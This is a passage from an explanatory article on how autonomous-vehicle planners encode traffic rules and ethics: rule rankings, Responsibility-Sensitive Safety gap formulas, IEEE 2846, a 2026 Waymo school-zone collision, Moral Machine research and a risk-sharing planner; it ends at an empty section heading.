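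The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. With that many rules, grouping is more or less unavoidable. ScenicRules has only 19 rules, but its developers count more than 10^35 possible ways to order them, so they sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups instead. For an ambulance on duty, for instance, the progress group could rank above the group of rules about staying on the correct part of the road.

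### From a ranking to a trajectory

Minimum-violation planning searches for the trajectory that violates the rules least. When the rules are ranked, the most direct method is to apply them one at a time. The planner keeps only the trajectories that violate the top rule least, then narrows these to the ones that violate the second rule least, and so on down the list. This method needs a complete ranking, but Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that developers can always refine a partial ranking into a complete one, and that a trajectory that is best under the complete ranking is also best under the partial one.

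The planner that Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues describe in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest priority class of rules and tries again. In one example, collisions are in the top class, lane keeping and the speed limit are in the middle, and comfort is at the bottom. The planner relaxes comfort first, then the middle class while enforcing comfort again, and then both. It allows violations of the collision rule only if all these attempts fail. At each step it keeps violations of the relaxed rules as small as it can, and it never relaxes physical limits such as maximum braking.

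Three classes give eight combinations to try, including the one that relaxes nothing, and twelve classes give 4,096. The search stops at the first combination that works.

Xiao and colleagues compare two trajectories by the highest class of rules that each violates, and prefer the one whose highest violated class is lower. If the class is the same, they prefer the trajectory with the smaller maximum score in it, so a maximum of 0.35 in the middle class is better than 0.40. If those scores are equal, the two trajectories count as equally good, even if one is far less comfortable. A longer version of the paper, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), fixes this by then comparing the lower classes.

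### Why weights are not the same as ranks

Most planners use a weighted sum instead of a ranking. They multiply each violation score by a weight, add up the results and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. If each violation score can only be 0 or 1, large enough weights on the important rules have the same effect as a ranking. For example, if four ranked rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, breaking the first adds 8 to the total, while breaking all the others adds 7.

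Weighting the rules is no longer equivalent to ranking them strictly when violations are measured by degree. Suppose the more important of two rules has a weight of 1,000 and the other a weight of 1. The first trajectory violates the important rule by 0.001 and obeys the other, for a total penalty of 1. The second obeys the important rule and violates the other by 5, for a total penalty of 5. The weighted planner picks the first trajectory, whereas a strict ranking picks the second. Raising the weight to 10,000 reverses the planner's choice, but a violation of 0.0001 would then cause the same disagreement. For any fixed weight, a small enough violation of the important rule can carry a lower penalty than a violation of the other rule.

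*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning* also describes practical problems with weights. They depend heavily on the scenario, people misinterpret them, and the scores often have to be rescaled before tuning. A ranking is easier to explain to a regulator, who can understand "collisions before lane keeping" without seeing the cost function.

Developers still use weights because a strict ranking is slow to compute. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, describes a compromise in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Its research planner sorts the rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and sets the tiers' weights orders of magnitude apart. It makes ten plans a second, and each typically takes 28 milliseconds to compute. Optimising the tiers one at a time would take several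 rounds per plan.

The Torc researchers say that this arrangement only biases the planner towards the higher tiers, so a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a safety violation. Even collision avoidance is a penalty in this planner. The penalties are also squared, so very small violations are barely penalized. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner obeyed the safety and regulatory rules about as often on average as the human drivers in the recordings. It did worse on some individual rules, including the speed limit, where compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower. The log of each planning cycle records how far the car broke each rule, so an engineer can at least see the trade-offs it made.

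*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning* has a different solution that keeps the ranking. Its planner sorts each rule's violation into a limited number of levels and combines the levels into a single number, with the most important rule first. With ten levels per rule, a trajectory at levels 0, 3 and 7 becomes 037, and one at 1, 0 and 0 becomes 100. An ordinary optimiser can then look for the trajectory with the smallest number. Sorting violations into levels loses some detail, because violations within the same level count as equal.

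### When a centimetre decides

Losing that detail may be a good thing. Under a strict ranking, the slightest improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping, and the required clearance from a parked van is one metre. The first of two possible trajectories passes the van at 99 centimetres and stays in its lane. The second passes at exactly one metre but spends several seconds on the wrong side of a solid line. If both do equally well on every higher-ranked rule, the car takes the second trajectory to gain one centimetre of clearance. Most drivers would think this absurd, and somebody following the car would not know why it had crossed the line.

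Xiao and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they used their method to grade driving. A trajectory fails their test if the software can find one that is even slightly better. They expected the test to fail too many trajectories in practice and suggested a "provisional pass" that would lead to further investigation.

A more general remedy is to set a threshold for each rule and ignore differences below it. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, combines this with a measure of risk, because a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. The score for each rule becomes

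score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

The risk can be the average violation, the worst possible violation or another summary of the possible outcomes. All trajectories with a risk at or below the threshold score zero, so the next rule determines which one is chosen. In the van example, a threshold of two centimetres would keep the car in its lane.

Wongpiromsarn tests the idea on a car travelling at 15 metres per second, with a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and this becomes more likely if the car slows down, because some people will take that as an invitation to cross. The collision rule, which is measured by the square of the impact speed, ranks highest, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort rank below these, with neither placed above the other.

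| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | Impact speed squared | Distance out of lane | Speed lost (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Keep speed, move over | 0 | 0 | 1 m | 0 |

If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the best trajectory is to keep going, since it breaks no other rule. Under a stricter limit, the car should brake to a stop, or move over if the lane-keeping threshold allows a metre. If the designer considers only the worst-case collision score and sets its threshold between 175 and 225, slowing gently is acceptable but keeping going is not. Slowing gently is then the best choice if the lane-keeping threshold is less than a metre. This result is uncomfortable because slowing gently is ten times as likely to cause a collision as keeping going, and its average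 collision score is nearly eight times as high.

The order of the rules is the same in all these cases. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for every choice of risk measure and threshold, and presents the method as a way to explain a choice to regulators. That seems right, but it means that publishing a ranking without its thresholds wouldn't reveal much about how a car will drive.

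Thresholds also leave part of the original problem unsolved. When every available trajectory exceeds a rule's threshold, the smallest reduction in the excess again outweighs all lower-priority rules. When several trajectories are under it, the car gains nothing on that rule by choosing the safest. The later *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* keeps this structure and presents an algorithm for finding the best policy. It repeatedly divides the range of possible policies into boxes, estimates the risk at the centre of each and discards those that can't contain the best policy. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one. This requires knowing in advance how quickly each risk can change as the policy changes, which may be hard to establish for real traffic. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on an artificial problem and in a simulation of merging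 onto a highway.

### Taking the order from people's judgments

Someone also has to choose the ranking. Censi and colleagues think public regulation should set the priorities for safety and liability, but they would let developers learn some of the others from data. The ScenicRules developers checked their own ranking against Reasonable Crowd, a public dataset in which people compared pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. Their ranking matched the majority preference about 81% of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical model, reached 82% after training on the same kind of data.

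The 81% agreement rate is close to that of the typical annotator, who agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time. However, the test left out the progress and comfort rules because of limits in the dataset. A strict ranking sacrifices those rules most readily, so the result provides little evidence about whether people would accept a large delay for a tiny gain in safety.

The developers then kept the safety-critical rules at the top and reordered the other groups separately for each scenario, which raised agreement to between 85% and 86%. They fitted each order to judgments about that same scenario, so the improvement may be smaller in new scenarios.

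In one scenario, where several pedestrians came close to the car, the default ranking favoured an evasive move such as a lane change because it put clearance above predictable driving. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. Putting predictability first for that scenario matched their preference. ScenicRules suggests that the rulebook may also need to distinguish violations caused by the car from those caused by other people, which reordering the existing rules cannot do.

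## Encoding a duty not to cause crashes

Some engineers start by asking whether the car or somebody else caused the problem, a question that a ranking of rules handles poorly. They think a car needs a few exact duties of care more than it needs the whole traffic code. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the best-known version of this view, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They did this work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought the same year.

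The duty of care comes from tort law, which covers compensation for harm. The duty requires people to take "reasonable care" when they do something that could injure others. Courts decide what that means case by case, usually after a crash, and their answers change over time. RSS replaces "reasonable care" with definitions a computer can check.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof instead of test results because road testing was impractical. They put the rate of fatal crashes at about one per million hours of human driving, and assumed the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take roughly 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They didn't think simulation would solve the problem, because a new planner might do something odd that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones.

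A car also can't guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a highway with vehicles on every side, nothing it does can stop one of them from hitting it. RSS therefore has the more limited aim that the car should never cause a crash and should compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes.

### Five common-sense rules

RSS turns five rules into mathematics. A car must not hit the vehicle in front, must not cut in recklessly, must take care where it can't see far, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The remaining rule is that right of way is given, not taken. For example, a car with a green light has priority over one that entered on red and is stuck in the intersection, but it must still brake if it has room to.

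The software calculates two minimum distances from every other road user, one along the road and one sideways. A situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short. The car must then make a "proper response", which depends on which distance became too short last. If the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, it must brake at no less than a set rate until the gap is long enough again. If it was drifting towards a vehicle alongside, it must stop drifting. When several vehicles are nearby, the car follows the strictest of the limits they impose. The definitions never require a car to speed up to avoid a road user approaching from behind, since that could conflict with braking for one in front.

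The proof follows from these definitions. A car that starts out safe can get into danger only by crossing the minimum distance, and the proper response at that point is still enough to prevent contact. If everyone on the road behaves this way, nobody collides. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for cars travelling one behind the other, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

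RSS still needs the traffic code to establish which route has priority at an intersection, and a developer who adopts RSS has to encode stop signs, speed limits and solid lines separately.

### How long the gap has to be

The RSS formula for following distance resembles the one in the German motorway rules, but allows for a car that is speeding up when the trouble starts:

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

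As in the German formula, v is the speed of the autonomous vehicle behind, w is the speed of the car in front, t is the response time, and the last two terms are the two cars' braking distances. The new variable, a, is the rate at which the autonomous vehicle may be accelerating when the car in front brakes. The autonomous vehicle keeps accelerating until it responds, so the first two terms give the distance it covers in that time, and v + a·t is its speed when it starts braking. It brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at no more than c. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

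Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds.

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during response time (m) | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| Rear car's braking distance (m) | 55.13 | 36.75 |
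| Front car's braking distance, subtracted (m) | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Required gap (m) | 40.38 | 22.00 |
| Required gap in seconds of travel | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Where people keep about one second behind the car ahead, or 20 metres at this speed, a car that keeps a 22-metre gap drives much like the rest. If it keeps a 40-metre gap, other drivers are likely to move into it. A 5-metre car in the middle of that gap would have 17.5 metres clear at each end, almost as much as everyone else keeps. But under the formula, its driver has cut in recklessly, because the autonomous vehicle needs 40 metres.

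RSS doesn't hold the autonomous vehicle responsible for the short gap, but requires it to restore a safe distance if it can. It has to slow by 3 or 4 metres per second, depending on how hard it brakes. As it returns to its old speed, it has to let the gap grow back to 40 metres, and then another car may move into it. The driver behind sees a car that keeps slowing down for no obvious reason. With the setting of 6 metres per second squared, the same cut-in would require it to slow by only about 1 metre per second.

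The shorter gap requires the car to be able to brake at 6 metres per second squared whenever it needs to, including on a wet road. Other choices change the gap even more. The settings in the Munich group's motorway rules, which assume a faster reaction and much stronger braking, would allow a gap of 7 metres at this speed.

One criticism of RSS is that the resulting driving depends entirely on the parameter values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues largely accept this. They note that if the parameter c were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, making normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to choose the values. Mobileye's follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), repeats that the model should produce agile driving instead of an over-defensive style that blocks traffic. Whether it does depends on the chosen values, which a proof of safety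 can't determine.

### What the car may assume about other people

Each parameter is also an expectation about someone's behaviour. Choosing a value for c, for example, means assuming that nobody ahead will brake harder than that. If somebody does, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. Human drivers constantly rely on such expectations without stating them. RSS makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them before a crash, which is a good reply to the complaint about parameters.

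The same applies to how pushy a car may be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful driver never makes anyone else slow down, because a car following that rule could hardly ever change lanes in dense traffic. RSS lets a car merge if the driver behind can respond with reasonable braking. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, says the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. A merge that seems normal in one city may therefore surprise people in another.

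RSS needs further assumptions about what the car can't see. At a junction where a building hides the main road, a car that allowed for a vehicle approaching at any speed would never pull out, so it may assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not run into the moving car's path. When a visible pedestrian is waiting at a red signal, the car may drive past at normal speed, and it isn't responsible if she steps out too late for it to stop. But on a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and the car must be ready to yield.

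In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for assumptions of this kind. In an overview given shortly before publication, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard describes common scenarios and lists what a safety model must take into account in each. When the automated vehicle is following another, the model must include an assumed limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. When someone is crossing the road, it must include assumed limits on their speed, how quickly they can change direction and how long they take to react. Other scenarios cover oncoming traffic and road users hidden from view.

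The standard represents the limits with symbols but doesn't give them values. A literature review that accompanies it shows why agreeing on numbers would be hard. Studies of pedestrians at intersections report average speeds between 1.5 and 1.9 metres per second, but maximum speeds of 4.6 in one case and 12.4 in another. At the time, IEEE could cite only two such assumptions in regulation. A German rule let a car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classed any braking above 5 as an emergency manoeuvre.

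IEEE (2024) describes a companion document, IEEE 3321, that offers methods for choosing values, but developers still make the choice. Two cars can therefore both follow IEEE 2846 and keep very different distances. The overview presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard with a framework for acceptable risk, which seems generous for a standard without numbers. IEEE's working group claims less, saying that the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

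### Ice, worn brakes and footballs

Even a parameter that everyone accepts may be wrong on a particular road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), an Intel-funded study, examines this problem. Braking depends on the tyres, surface, slope and curve, and no car has exact data on all of these. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the car behind has its wheels on ice slightly to one side.

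By one calculation, two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, need a gap of about 40 metres if both brake well. If the rear car might be on ice while the front car still brakes well, the gap must be almost 700 metres. A developer who used one setting for all conditions would have to keep the larger gap even on a dry summer day, which other drivers would hardly tolerate.

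Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small sets. One might cover a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a steep road with ice. Engineers prove the safe distance for each set, and the software switches between sets using the weather, the map and what it observes. The proof holds as long as the software has picked the right set. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this can look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere, but argue that the uncertainty becomes easier to manage. That is plausible for rain, which a car can detect, but less convincing for worn brakes, although they suggest that a car could test its brakes periodically.

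The same method can cover people as well as roads. Koopman and colleagues say traffic would be permanently gridlocked if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out. Human drivers judge the risk from context. In the researchers' example, the software assumes that a child is unlikely to be in the road in the middle of the night and more likely to be there when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car slows to a crawl.

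### The careful and competent driver

Such context is central to a broader benchmark that compares the car with a careful and competent human driver. British law now uses a standard of this type. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes argues that society has already decided how safe is safe enough through the duties it places on human drivers. In the United States, drivers must act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their speed and movement. He thinks engineers should make this duty of care the car's top-level safety goal and translate it into engineering terms, with some freedom for each developer.

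Gerdes's work with colleagues at Ford began by asking whether the company's policy of always following the law applies to automated driving. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he explains that they looked beyond the traffic code to appeal court decisions and judges' instructions to juries. These sources describe what drivers owe one another in far more detail than the code does. They also let engineers define "reasonable" without relying on a manufacturer's opinion.

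The duties to keep a lookout and control speed apply before anything goes wrong, but tests based on a human driver often start at a dangerous moment. They reconstruct that moment, simulate how a driver with a chosen reaction time and braking strength would respond, and compare the result with what the car did. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) makes the related criticism that benchmarks for critical events, though useful, miss many of the ethical choices in everyday driving.

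### A collision outside a school

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The fullest public account is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

At about 8:30 on a clear morning, the car dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left and drove north, empty, past a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, passing between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour in a school zone with a limit of 25. It had left a 15-mile-per-hour zone about 40 feet before the crash, or 1.6 seconds at that speed.

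Waymo presented the event as evidence of safety. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. If that is right, the human driver's impact would have carried more than five times as much energy. The Robot Report pointed out that outsiders could hardly verify the figure, since Waymo had not released a video. NTSB investigators have since used footage from the car and from a school camera.

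But the comparison seems to assume that the human driver would approach at the same speed as the car. Regulators asked about the car's behavior before the girl appeared. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation on January 28 with a notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), saying it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. It will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools and how the company responded after the impact.

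Rough arithmetic shows how much the approach speed could matter. Braking from 17 miles per hour to 6 takes about the same distance as braking from 16 to a stop at the same rate. So if the car had still been going 15, the limit in force 40 feet earlier, and had braked equally hard from the same place, it might have stopped before reaching the girl. This calculation assumes constant braking and ignores how her position would have changed, so it can't settle what would have happened. But it does show that a car can react better than an attentive person and still do worse than a careful driver who had slowed down beforehand.

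Neither agency has said that the car was going too fast. As of early September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA's investigation also appeared to be open.

### Not being to blame

Whatever rules Waymo's software uses, the collision is a hard case for RSS. The girl came out from between two stopped vehicles, and RSS lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't do that. A car could therefore follow RSS and still hit her.

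Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give another example, in which three cars are in one lane of a highway and the front one has stopped. The middle car swerves away at the last moment, and the last car, which had kept a safe distance from the middle car, hits the stopped one. Under RSS the last car isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the middle car would keep its own safe distance. The middle car behaved improperly but wasn't in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whom to blame. They observe that highway drivers commonly keep much less than the distance needed to be sure of stopping, which at 30 metres per second is about 45 metres behind the middle car, even with very strong braking.

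Critics can fairly object that a car designed to avoid blame may accept harm it could have prevented. The rule that a car must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another partly answers this objection, since the car can't simply drive into someone who has made a mistake. But the duty to take evasive action begins only once the situation is dangerous and the other person has responded wrongly. In Santa Monica, slowing down earlier would have helped more than any manoeuvre after the girl came into view.

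RSS can require that too. Its limits on what a car may assume about hidden road users can vary by place, so a developer or regulator could set stricter ones for streets around a school at drop-off time. Preparing for a child behind every parked vehicle in the city would cause gridlock, but that is a weak reason not to drive at 10 miles per hour for one block at half past eight in the morning. Somebody still has to decide which streets and hours need the stricter limits and how much delay to accept for a smaller risk to a child, and the RSS formulas have no term for that trade-off.

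## Encoding limits on how risk is shared

A planner can weigh a child's safety against a few seconds of delay only if someone has assigned numbers to both. Some researchers think the ethics in a car's software should deal with how much risk each manoeuvre puts on each person. A car passing a cyclist can swing wide and drive closer to oncoming traffic, or hold its line and leave the cyclist less room. Probably nobody gets hurt either way, but a fleet makes this choice thousands of times a day, and a slight bias towards its own passengers would eventually lead to injured cyclists.

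Public debate about the ethics of these cars started somewhere else, with crashes in which somebody is certain to die.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on an online game that had collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each round, a car is about to crash and the player chooses between two outcomes. In one round, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

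The rounds vary nine things: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are inside or outside the car, and whether the car has to swerve. Players most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an elderly one. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster that includes France and Latin America. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

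The players chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues don't claim that governments should follow the players' preferences, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

The format may have produced some of these preferences, since a player who thinks age shouldn't matter still has to pick someone to save. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran a similar survey in the United States and Britain and gave some participants a third option, to treat both groups equally. When choosing between men and women, 87.7% saved the women if they had to pick a group, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Most people also wanted the car to ignore fitness and status. In a follow-up study, however, 53.1% still preferred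 to spare people who were obeying the law.

Even the evidence that people prefer to save more lives is less certain than it looks. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book that says 81.6% of participants in the follow-up study wanted to save the larger group. He checked the supplementary data and found that the book appears to have swapped the figures: 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose the larger group. That result is also hard to interpret, because someone who counts every life equally might save the larger group for that reason.

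### Dilemmas and ordinary driving

Many researchers doubt that stark choices about whom to kill help anyone design a car. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) summarises the objection by Sven Nyholm, Jilles Smids and others that cars on ordinary trips are unlikely ever to face such a choice. Johannes Himmelreich focuses on mundane situations instead. A car with a poor view of a crosswalk ahead can slow down and hold up traffic, or keep its speed and put a hidden pedestrian at more risk. Developers have to make this decision for every car in the fleet instead of leaving it to a human driver on the spot.

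Players of the game also know exactly who will die and what kind of person each victim is, which is information no car has. Hölzer points out that current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them.

The trolley problem, the philosophers' thought experiment behind the game, also differs from driving because it has a default outcome. A runaway trolley will stay on its track and kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In a 2021 paper on the comparison, Geisslinger et al. note that a car's planner has no such default because it computes every trajectory, so going straight on is as much a decision as swerving.

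Defenders of dilemmas reply that an unrealistic case can isolate a choice of values that real cases obscure. The philosopher Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases on similar grounds in 2020, and Awad and colleagues argue that society needs to agree on principles however rare the crashes are. A planner that gives passengers and pedestrians different weights already favors one group's safety over the other's, even if no dilemma ever occurs. But the planner faces choices that the game did not include, such as whether to raise one person's risk from 1% to 4% so that another's falls from 6% to 4%.

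### German and European requirements

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published rules in 2017. As Awad and colleagues describe them, Rule 7 puts human life above animal life when a car can't protect both. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with what the Moral Machine's players wanted. Rule 9 also leaves unclear whether developers may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save many.

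According to Hölzer, Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving similarly requires a car's accident-avoidance system to aim to avoid and reduce harm, to give human life the highest priority, and not to weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. This ban seems to concern the value of a life, so it probably doesn't stop a car from slowing down near a school, where the software uses age to predict who might run into the road.

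The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, doesn't cause a collision with somebody else, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to slow down more than it can manage. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote his review as a doctoral student, concludes that braking should be the default in any crash scenario. Braking is easier to predict and adds fewer new dangers. This is a sensible default, though the Waymo car that swerved around a fallen scooter rider shows why a developer would want to allow exceptions.

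In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission treated dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) quote the first of the group's twenty recommendations, under which automated vehicles must reduce, or at least not increase, physical harm to their users and other road users, compared with the harm that conventional driving does to these groups. The experts also wanted vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, to be protected about as well as everyone else.

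An engineer could read the first recommendation in two ways. Suppose a fleet prevents ten serious injuries to passengers but causes two more to cyclists. The fleet passes if the test is total harm, but fails if each group has to be at least as safe as before. The recommendation mentions groups, which favours the stricter reading. Hölzer makes the related point that fewer crashes overall can hide a shift of risk from people inside cars to people outside them.

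Manufacturers have a reason to prefer the looser reading, because surveys suggest that people want to ride in cars that put passengers first.

### A planner that scores everyone's risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to turn the European recommendations into working software. The journal version came out in February 2023, and the code is public.

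Their planner generates many candidate trajectories and estimates, for each one, the risk to every road user it has detected. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

risk = p × H

The probability p comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm H runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, that change is

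Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is simply their speed relative to each other, and the fraction divides it between them according to mass. Suppose a 1,600-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist doing 5, who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. Their relative speed is 5 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 and the car's by only 0.3.

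A second formula turns the change in speed into harm:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted these to a US government database of crash reports, separately for people inside and outside vehicles, so that H approximates the probability of a serious injury. They left out property damage and all personal characteristics, including age and sex.

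A trajectory lasts several seconds, and the danger to a cyclist at one moment is closely tied to the danger a moment later, so the planner can't treat these as separate risks. It uses the highest value of p × H along the trajectory.

The next step is to set a maximum acceptable risk, which must be above zero for the car to move at all. The car may take a trajectory that exceeds this maximum for anyone only if every other option is at least as unacceptable. In one illustration, overtaking two cyclists would be too risky, so the car stays behind them. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that society already sets such maximums without stating them, since a speed limit implies a judgment about how much danger to accept for faster traffic.

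The planner then scores the remaining trajectories for risk, comfort and progress, and follows the one with the lowest total. The risk score combines four principles.

| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Least total risk (the "Bayes" principle) | The average of everyone's risks |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between any two people |
| Protecting the worst-off ("maximin") | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
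| Responsibility | A discount on risks to people who are responsible for them |

The planner combines these in a weighted sum, subtracting the discount, instead of ranking them strictly. Only the ceiling works like a ranked rule.

Responsibility can come from breaking a traffic rule, from having had room to avoid the danger, or from driving a heavy vehicle. Motorists always bear a little responsibility, because cars and trucks create most of the danger on the road. The planner gives less weight to the safety of a person who causes a dangerous situation, but it always gives some.

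### Three people and two manoeuvres

An invented case shows how these principles can conflict. A car with one passenger approaches a cyclist from behind while a pedestrian stands at the opposite kerb. In manoeuvre A, the car stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. In manoeuvre B, it moves over, closer to the pedestrian and oncoming traffic. The example uses far higher risks than normal driving involves, to keep the arithmetic simple.

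| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total risk | Average difference between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks A. One that minimises the highest risk to any one person picks B, where that risk is 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the cyclist under A. A ceiling of 0.05 on individual risk also leads to B because it excludes A. A ceiling of 0.03 would exclude both manoeuvres, and the planner would then choose between them on risk alone, without considering comfort or progress.

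Both answers are defensible. In A, the cyclist bears two-thirds of the risk and gets none of the benefit of the trip. But B cuts the cyclist's risk by a third by making the pedestrian's four times as high, and the pedestrian could fairly ask why she should bear more risk for the cyclist's sake.

If the planner uses only average risk and equality, its choice depends on the ratio of the equality weight to the average-risk weight. Manoeuvre B has an average risk 0.01 higher than A's, and A has an inequality score 0.033 higher than B's. The car therefore picks B if the ratio is above about 0.3, and A if it is below. Ratios of 0.2 and 0.4 would put the extra danger on different people, but few people have a considered opinion about which ratio is right.

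The equality principle can also give bad results when used alone. A third manoeuvre that gave everyone a risk of 0.07 would be perfectly equal but worse for all three people than A. Combining the principles prevents this only if the weight on equality isn't too large. With the two principles above, the planner would prefer the third manoeuvre to A if the weight on equality were more than 1.2 times the weight on average risk.

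The planner's version of protecting the worst-off minimizes the greatest possible harm, regardless of how likely it is. Suppose the cyclist has a 10% chance of a collision with harm 0.6 in A, and a 5% chance of a faster collision with harm 0.8 in B. If nobody else could suffer worse harm, this principle favors A, even though the cyclist's risk is lower in B. Two engineers could therefore both encode "protect the worst-off", one using harm and the other using risk, and build cars that make opposite choices.

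### Two thousand simulated scenarios

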